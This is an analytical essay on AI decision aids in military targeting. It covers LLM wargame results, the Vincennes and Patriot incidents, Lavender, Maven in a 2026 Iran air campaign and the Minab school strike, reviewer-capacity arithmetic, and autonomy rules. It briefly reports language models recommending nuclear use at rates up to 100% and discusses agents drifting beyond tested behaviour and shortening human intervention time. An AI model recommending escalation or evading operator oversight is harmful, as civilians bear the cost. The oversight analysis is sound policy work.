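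How a language model acts when playing a head of state may be a poor guide to how it would advise a military staff. A leader's move takes effect and shapes every later turn, but an officer can reject an adviser's proposal before it does any harm. Rivera and colleagues consider advice safer for this reason, but warn that people may come to approve it with little thought.

However, giving a model the role of adviser does not make it restrained. The models in Touchent's game and in the benchmark were all advisers, and they recommended nuclear use at rates from under 2% to 100%. The objective and the negative consequences that the prompt mentioned seem to have mattered much more than the role.

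Advisers also usually offer several options, and a model that ranks a nuclear threat first in 10% of crises might list one far more often. These experiments mostly recorded the model's own choice, so they cannot show how often officers would see such an option or how they would respond. The George Mason game came closest to testing this, but its human players learned of GPT-4's suggestions too late to use them.

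A more informative experiment would give comparable staffs the same crisis, let only some of them use the aid, and compare the orders they issued. It would need to use the staffs' own aid, with its usual instructions and documents, because Jensen and colleagues warn that a working system may behave differently from the model alone. Testers would also have to repeat the experiment whenever the supplier changed the model. In the peaceful version of the game by Rivera and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about twice as high as its successor, GPT-4.

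## What wartime use has shown

Military crews were making fatal mistakes in reading their screens long before today's AI. Official inquiries into two cases, from 1988 and 2003, are still among the clearest public accounts of people using a machine's output with about a minute to decide.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks many aircraft at once by radar, correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain, William Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

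According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship detected the airliner about seven minutes before Rogers decided to fire. Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision, during a gun battle with small Iranian boats. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, put the captain's "decision window" at less than a minute.

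Early in the incident, an operator picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14s were using and wrongly announced that the airliner was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield the flight was leaving, and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

Another crew member then reported several times that the aircraft was losing altitude, although their own display showed it climbing. A senior officer passed this on to Rogers without checking the nearest console. Crist attributed the misreading to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit. This resembles the arrow from orientation back to observation in Boyd's drawing. Crist's explanation is plausible, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman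 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that investigators had never satisfactorily explained the misreading.

The control room's equipment and staffing made it less likely that anyone would check the altitude. Time pressure alone does not explain the lapse, because reading one number takes a second or two. The large screens in front of Rogers, which he was using to follow the boats, could not show altitude live. He had also moved the best air-defence officer to another post and replaced him with someone less experienced, which Crist thought had removed a double check.

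The ship had permission to engage at 20 miles, but Rogers held fire for roughly two minutes, until the aircraft was about nine miles away. Although waiting is worthwhile if it brings a reliable report, the report he received in that time was false and probably made him more confident in his mistaken judgment.

Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and the crew would have treated it as "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. If Crowe was right, accurate reports might not have saved the flight, because the ship's default assumption of hostility mattered more. Crist ordered a correction to local directives, which had told crews to presume every aircraft coming from Iran was an enemy.

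### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile crews mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Their software had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, so two of the 11 (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

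The Tornado was about a minute's flying time away, according to a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the software's criteria for a radar-homing missile were too broad. They covered missiles from around the world, while British investigators thought they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

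The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust it. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot's two mistakes amounted to only one per 20,500 flights, but they made up nearly one in five of its engagements because there were so few missiles to shoot at. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of the total.

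Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed the classification problem, but crews were not told about it in training, which drilled routines and gave little practice in judgement. Hawley therefore puts much of the blame on designers, trainers and commanders who made their decisions years before the war. An operator who has not been told about a flaw can hardly be expected to discover it with only a minute to decide.

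Advice to trust the system would have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, because Aegis measured altitude, but it would have misled a Patriot crew, whose system inferred what an object was. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the Navy had never advertised that it could. A more useful rule for both crews would have been to check an object's label against its measurements, which is easier if the display shows them together.

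### Gaza and Ukraine

In 1988 and 2003, an approaching aircraft limited the time to decide. In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, the Israeli army largely set its own pace. It used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the software had produced 100 targets a day during a war in 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before that. Those figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

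Another system, Lavender, rates how likely people are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, which had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's marks were wrong.

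The Israeli army disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denies that it is a list of approved targets, and says that analysts must independently verify each target. Both accounts may be partly true, since tired officers can skip verification that the rules require. Records of how long analysts had each file open would largely settle the question, but none are public.

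If the officers' figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would be wrongly marked, and checking only that each target is male would leave every wrongly marked man on the list. The experiments in which Israeli personnel trusted a targeting aid less than they trusted human intelligence officers suggest more caution toward AI than such brief checks do. But experiments can't easily reproduce a wartime queue of thousands of names, or a superior who wants more targets by the evening.

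Ukraine's Delta mainly shows people what is happening by putting drone video, satellite images, sensor data and soldiers' reports on a shared map. One unit can then see a vehicle that another unit's drone has found. Ukraine has kept using and expanding Delta through years of war, which suggests that troops find it useful, although there seems to be no public comparison of similar units with and without it. The shared map is also a valuable target. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that hackers had sent malicious software to Delta users from a defence ministry employee's email account.

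Some Ukrainians who work with drones are sceptical about leaving detection to software. One told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage. Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Object recognition has probably improved a good deal since then, but enemies can also improve their camouflage.

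### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Two years earlier, Central Command had described using machine learning to help identify targets for a night of strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first such public statement about individual US strikes. In the Iran war, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

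Klare writes that Maven matched units and weapons to targets and also let commanders list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it could analyze damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. This quick assessment catches only some errors, because a report can confirm that a missile destroyed the intended building without showing that the building was a school.

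It is unclear how much the AI contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites came from lists that staff had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be right if Maven sorted and ranked targets from those lists.

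Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools sifted data in seconds and helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". According to The New Indian Express's summary of his account, people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. No public reporting contradicts this, but none establishes how long a person spent on each target or whether that person had any information from outside Maven.

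The opening strikes were meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The forecast behind that plan proved at least partly wrong. Iran soon responded with what Army investigators called the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Iran's response might have been heavier without the strikes. Public accounts do not attribute the forecast to AI. They describe Maven finding, ranking and assigning targets, so the campaign is much better evidence for faster targeting than for anticipatory command.

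### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

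The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The US military still classified the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

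The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its classification. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. The age of the imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. Perhaps the picture was unclear, or the officials did not recognise what it showed.

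In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. According to The New Indian Express, staff had days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

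Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's classification stayed high throughout. Four reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors would together miss only one in 16, but they may catch none of the errors in a database entry they all trust. It is unclear whether Central Command ordered an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

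Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have looked beyond the entry, since their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such staff across several Pentagon teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory, though they had become routine in recent years, and it is uncertain whether one would have exposed the error.

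Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. If they took the absence of a warning to mean the record was sound, they were relying on a feature that may not have existed. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of automation bias.

The strikes on Iran began at 9.45 that morning. A Minab resident told Amnesty International (2026) that school staff began calling parents at around 10.00 to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45.

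The school posed no threat that required a quick strike. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially in an operation launched by choice. A building cannot move, so delaying this strike to check the target would probably have done little harm, even if other strikes depended on surprise. Under the theory of acting on a forecast, staff should wait in such a case unless they are almost certain. The staff apparently were almost certain, so they would also have needed a rule requiring a fresh check however confident they felt.

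### Who was at fault

Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in it, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that an automated check was feasible. Its value also depends on how many errors it misses and how many sound targets it flags, neither of which is public.

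Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but a less convincing defence of how Central Command used Maven, because staff reportedly relied on software for a check that nobody had shown it could do.

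The wrong classification was years older than the campaign, and repeated human reviews had missed it, so a slower process without Maven might have led to the same strike. Staff without Maven might also have been unable to prepare 1,000 targets in time, and a shorter list might have left out the school. But Guard naval sites were high on Central Command's list, so this site might have stayed on it anyway.

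The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and another at Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people (Hindustan Times). It found that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". The findings are not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on them.

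The Pentagon has not published its own review. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead it (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026)), and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026)). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the review until after the November elections. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what Maven displayed about the site, whether it showed the date of the imagery, or how long each reviewer looked.

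### Missing comparisons

Investigators study disasters far more closely than strikes that go as planned, so the best-known cases cannot show how often decision aids fail. The Patriot record is unusually informative because the Army counted its successes as well as its mistakes. For Iran, the public has a total number of targets and a few documented errors. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a rights group's count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, but that total cannot show how many died in strikes on targets that Maven recommended.

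Even a complete count of errors would need careful reading, because software can make each decision more accurate and still lead to more wrong strikes. As a hypothetical example, if Maven halved the share of targets that were wrong but let a force attack more than twice as many targets, the number of wrong strikes would rise.

| | Targets a day | Share wrong | Wrong strikes a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
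| Without Maven | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| With Maven, an average day | 340 | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| With Maven, the first day | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

The software halved the error rate, but wrong strikes on an average day more than tripled because there were many more strikes. Which figure matters more depends partly on whether the extra strikes shortened the war, which is even harder to establish.

Comparing the Iran campaign with an earlier one would not isolate Maven's effect either. The Pentagon expanded its use of Maven and cut its civilian-harm staff at around the same time, so a rise in errors could come from either change. The wars also differed in their targets, weapons and rules. A better method would be to have analysts recheck a random sample of the first day's targets with current imagery, then compare sites that had passed through different reviews. The Pentagon has the records to do this.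 It could also run Palantir's new check over the whole target list to see whether the check flags the school.

### Port Shuaiba

The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six American soldiers. No public account describes AI playing any part. The case is relevant to anticipatory command because soldiers say the Army had good warning that an attack was likely.

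Soldiers at the port told CBS News that before the war they had seen intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list. Others said that commanders had heard warnings that the building was vulnerable to drones. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a soldier who told investigators that the bunker had no doors and that troops were still filling sandbags on the day the war began. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics for the region, told investigators that the site had adequate bunkers, high barriers and upgraded doors, and that the unit had rehearsed for air attacks.

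The soldiers had been sheltering since 7.00 that morning. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced that it was safe to come out, and they took off their protective gear. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. Radar had not detected it and no alarm sounded, so there was no time to decide how to respond. Faster software for analysing radar reports would not have helped, because there was no report to analyse.

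The earlier warnings could have helped, since they left time to strengthen the roof, bring in drone defences or move people elsewhere. A commander can reverse most of these preparations, but they still use resources, including equipment that might have protected another base.

The commanders had moved the operations centre from a nearby Army base to the port to disperse troops whom Iran might attack, and had made their own prediction, judging that a commercial site would deter Iran from striking. They therefore had two conflicting predictions and relied on the wrong one. A better forecasting system might have helped them choose, but only if they had been willing to reverse the move.

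The Army's review concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties, and its published parts recommend no disciplinary action. One survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an outside investigation. The warnings may look clearer in hindsight than they were, because Iran's target list probably included many sites that its drones never hit. A count of those sites would show how well the list predicted attacks, but the Army has not published one, and more than 50 pages of its report are completely blank.

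## Human control when time is short

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene. They were worried about more than weapons that choose their own targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human control means being able in practice to understand, question, change or stop a decision, and that takes time as well as authority.

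### What an attacker has to judge

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, these precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The civilian harm that an attacker expects is disproportionate if it is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

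Suppose a decision aid marks a missile launcher parked beside a block of flats, and an officer checks the picture and agrees that it is a launcher. The officer still doesn't know how many people are in the flats, whether a smaller weapon would do, or whether the launcher will soon drive somewhere empty. Software could help with those questions. It helps less with judging the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plans. Destroying the launcher matters a lot if friendly troops must pass within its range tonight, and much less if they are going another way. Someone therefore still has a duty to judge proportionality after the officer approves the label.

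The word "feasible" makes the duty depend on the circumstances, and the law sets no minimum time for verification. A crew with a minute before impact can verify very little and may still act lawfully. A staff planning to hit a building on a date its own government chose has a much weaker excuse for skipping checks.

Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that putting a human in the loop is not enough and that the whole process of choosing targets needs redesigning. Crootof cites the *Vincennes* as an example of automation bias, but it fits poorly because Aegis had recorded the airliner's altitude correctly and the crew misread it. Crootof's argument is better supported by a cited review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Perfect identification would presumably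 not have prevented the other half, so a reviewer who checks only whether a target is correctly identified would miss other causes of civilian harm.

Crootof also points to a gap in accountability, since nobody is criminally liable for an attack if nobody acted wilfully. Crootof accepts that standard but wants a way to compensate the victims of accidents, which would also give armed forces a reason to prevent them. At present, an officer who approved a wrong target can truthfully say that the screen showed a military site, and the people who designed the process may never have to answer for the mistake.

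### How many reviewers it takes

Whether there is time to check depends partly on how many people are available. If the work can be shared out evenly,

$$\text{reviewers needed} = \frac{\text{targets} \times \text{minutes per target}}{\text{minutes available}}$$

The following figures are illustrative, for 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

| Review per target | Total work | Reviewers working continuously | People on eight-hour shifts |
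| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | 1,000 hours | 42 | 125 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14 | 42 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 3.5 | 11 |

Reviewing each target for an hour on a day with 1,000 strikes would take 125 people on eight-hour shifts, which is not an outlandish number for a major air campaign. Crootof notes that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm before the Trump administration eliminated the posts. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the same review would have taken around 43 people.

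The real number of reviewers would be higher, partly because targets arrive in bursts. If a lawyer, an imagery analyst and a civilian-harm specialist each needed an hour per target, the figures in the first row would triple, and such specialists are scarce. But staff can review many targets before a war starts. About four people working eight-hour shifts could review 900 of the 1,000 targets in the 30 days beforehand. The other 100 would need just over four reviewers working continuously on the day itself, and a five-minute recheck of the 900 would need about three more. Skipping the recheck would be risky, since the Minab school was on the target list because of an old classification.

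For planned strikes, there is often too little time for checks because there are too few staff or because someone set an early deadline. But a crew facing an incoming missile may have only a minute, and more reviewers would not give it more time. Any real control has to come earlier, when a commander decides where an automatic mode may operate, against what kinds of object and for how long. This can work well if the commander knows how the system tends to fail, which the Patriot crews in 2003 had not learned in training.

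### Rules written for weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for that judgment. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons may still find possible targets and show them to the operator.

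US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires most autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and by three again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment. The directive is therefore most permissive where there is least time to decide. That is reasonable for defense against missiles and drones, but crewed aircraft also count as equipment, and a Patriot battery once mistook one for a missile.

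The directive covers only weapons, so it leaves out software that just recommends targets to an officer. This is a large omission, because a cruise missile that hits exactly the building an officer selected has arguably met all the directive's requirements, even if the building is a school. Several of those requirements would suit decision aids well. Users must be able to audit a weapon's data sources, testers must try the weapon against an adaptive enemy, and an autonomous weapon that went through senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms change substantially.

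CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a program that directs a drone swarm by itself, but not a decision aid that needs a person to click to approve each recommendation, although CSIS says it wants to include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, arguing that nobody agrees on what an autonomous weapon is. Even a perfect definition of autonomy would miss the case where a person formally decides but in practice goes along with the machine.

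The directive may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is the latest public one. The memorandum does cover decision aids, because it requires all AI in national security to be controllable. It defines this as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. For a targeting aid, correction after the outcome can come too late to prevent harm.

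The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. People now initiate actions, but the revised doctrine envisages AI initiating them while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If the reviewer is too busy to respond, a strike that needs approval does not happen, but one that a person only monitors goes ahead. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

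The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, including decision aids. It is an American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed. It calls for states to test systems throughout their life and to train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. These are the right subjects, but the declaration is not legally binding and doesn't specify how much training or testing is enough.

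The UN talks, by contrast, could produce binding rules, but only for autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair. Human Rights Watch welcomes the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A November 2024 version, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would ban the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

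On 21 November 2026 the treaty's member states agreed to spend two more years on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They left open whether it will be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement, that the United States and Russia opposed one, and that delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate".

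In a 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, whereas a warehouse is military only if an army is using it, so machines would not have to make some of the hardest judgements. The proposal would not affect an officer who orders a strike on a warehouse because a decision aid recommended it.

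Armed forces don't agree on the wording of human control. The Australian Army's professional journal The Cove quotes "appropriate human oversight" from a British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO, while 42 states have called for "meaningful human control". Whether an officer complies with any of these phrases depends on what the officer can find out in the time available, so an officer could comply in 20 seconds in one case and fail to in 20 minutes in another.

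Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that attention to autonomous weapons has overshadowed decision-support software, which may matter more. Applying the rules for those weapons to decision aids would not be enough. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, show that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't transfer to another. An operator can stop a runaway weapon by switching it off, but a decision aid does harm when an officer is convinced by its output, and that officer then has no reason to switch it off.

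The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 was likewise mainly about weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated in February and March. The Pentagon wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use" and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Crootof takes Anthropic's warning as good evidence that the technology was unreliable, since contractors rarely criticize their own products, but doubts that private companies should be the check on military AI. The government also reasonably worries that a commander could lose a tool in the middle of a war if its supplier objected to how the commander was using it. The June memorandum made the government's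 position general policy. Under it, no company may be able to block the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with firms that want to limit government use. The memorandum applies this to companies with a repeated pattern of such conduct and allows waivers of up to a year. Neither side's position would have determined how long an officer must examine a target that Claude had helped to rank.

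### Who gets the saved time

Critics of fast targeting say that speed turns approval into a formality. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people may not think critically enough about a machine's output, and they object to the word "support" because it assumes the software strengthens the human role. Supporters argue that decision aids take over clerical work and leave people more time to think. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, promised in June 2026 that a new network of AI agents would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of targeting.

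The same decision aid can give an analyst more time for judgement or less, depending on how many targets the commander wants. Suppose an analyst spends 30 minutes on each target, 25 gathering information and five judging it, and an aid cuts the gathering to five minutes. If the number of targets stays the same, the analyst can spend 25 minutes judging each one. If the number triples, the analyst has five minutes to judge each, as before. If it rises sixfold, the analyst has only five minutes per target, and gathering information uses all of them.

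The effect on human control therefore depends on how commanders set the workload, which no software feature can settle. The public evidence suggests that commanders have used much of the saved time to make more targeting decisions, and the US Army's goal of 1,000 such decisions an hour is consistent with this. Faster work could still benefit civilians if commanders ordered that some of the saved time be spent checking who lives near a target.

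### Remedies and their cost in speed

A time floor would bar anyone from approving certain strikes until a set time had passed. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 fixed sites would take 167 hours, or about a day for seven reviewers working continuously. The delay to any one of these strikes would be trivial. The floor should not apply to missile defence, and a mobile launcher might escape during the delay. A floor guarantees a useful opportunity to think, but it is easy to evade because an officer can open the file and do something else until the time has passed.

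A second review catches more errors if it doesn't rely on the same information as the first. Suppose 100 targets are wrong, 60 because of an error in the shared database and 40 because of something visible in the imagery. A reviewer who trusts the database and catches 80% of the visible errors lets 68 wrong targets through. A second reviewer who works the same way still lets about 62 through. If the second reviewer instead starts from fresh imagery, without seeing the database entry, and catches 80% of all errors, only about 14 get through. Either kind of second review doubles the staff time, but the commander waits hardly any longer if the two reviewers work in parallel.

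Software could do some of this with less staff time. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each flag took 20 minutes to resolve, the check would add about 17 hours of one reviewer's time. Public maps can also be wrong or out of date, and an enemy could tamper with them, so a target that raises no flag should not count as verified.

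Displaying the age and source of the data beside each recommendation adds a few seconds of reading, but replacing old data can take days. If 200 of 1,000 targets need new pictures and satellites and drones can photograph 50 of them a day, the work will take four days. The force can attack the other 800 in the meantime. A commander who needs to hit all 1,000 at once for surprise would have to start the photography earlier or accept a shorter list. Of these remedies, displaying the data's age and source seems the easiest to defend for planned strikes, because reviewers can see which records need their time.

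Rejection rates can show that reviewers have stopped reviewing. If a share *e* of recommendations is wrong and people reject a share *r*, then even if every rejection is correct, the share of errors that gets through is at least

$$1-\frac{r}{e}$$

With 10% of recommendations wrong and 2% rejected, at least 80% of the errors pass. But nobody knows the error rate, *e*, in the middle of a campaign, and very good software would also produce a low rejection rate. Supervisors could estimate the share of errors that reviewers miss by planting known ones. If they add 20 false targets to a queue of 1,000 and reviewers catch five, the reviewers are missing about three-quarters of errors of that kind. This adds 2% to the workload, plus the effort of ensuring that no planted target becomes an order. A quota for rejections would be a mistake, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting good targets.

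### Testing agents before and after fielding

Testing takes time before a system is fielded but adds little or no delay to a decision. It is getting harder, however, with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

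A case for fielding a system needs a claim about it, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in use. Richard and colleagues think the argument is now the weak part. An agent may handle a task correctly many times in testing, but if it remembers earlier sessions, it is no longer quite the system that was tested, even if nobody has changed its code. It may also consult a source or recruit another agent that was not part of the test.

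Good evidence of an agent's reliability is slow to collect. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge each run, that is 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks for one person. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, the evidence would be out of date at about the time it was complete. More testers would help, and so would automatic scoring where the right answer is clear, but questions of proportionality don't have clear right answers.

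Richard and colleagues recommend narrower claims, such as that an agent behaves acceptably within a defined mission, and limits that software enforces while the agent runs. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date and monitoring to continue after fielding. These measures would slow adoption, and an agent that reaches a limit may have to stop and wait for a person. They leave a full assessment of human supervision to later research but warn that delegation between agents can shorten the time an operator has to intervene. Some narrow claims are already fairly easy to test. For example, it is hard to show that an agent's targets are sound, but much easier to show that it can't propose a target whose latest photograph is seven years old.

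## Changes proposed to doctrine and organisation

The Pentagon has allowed very little time for testing new AI models. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. The order is part of *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. A single claim about an agent's reliability can require 500 hours of evidence, which three full-time testers could just about collect in 30 days. Hegseth also set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

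### What the Pentagon has ordered

Hegseth gave each service and combatant command 30 days to name an AI integration lead, who develops AI tools alongside methods of fighting. He also told the department to redesign its procedures as if today's AI had existed when people first wrote them. The instruction requires new doctrine but does not supply any.

Under the memorandum, future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Usage is easy to count, but the count would include officers who approve every recommendation without reading it. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. This could discourage comparisons between staffs with and without an aid, which are the most lacking, although an exercise in which only half the staffs have one should still qualify.

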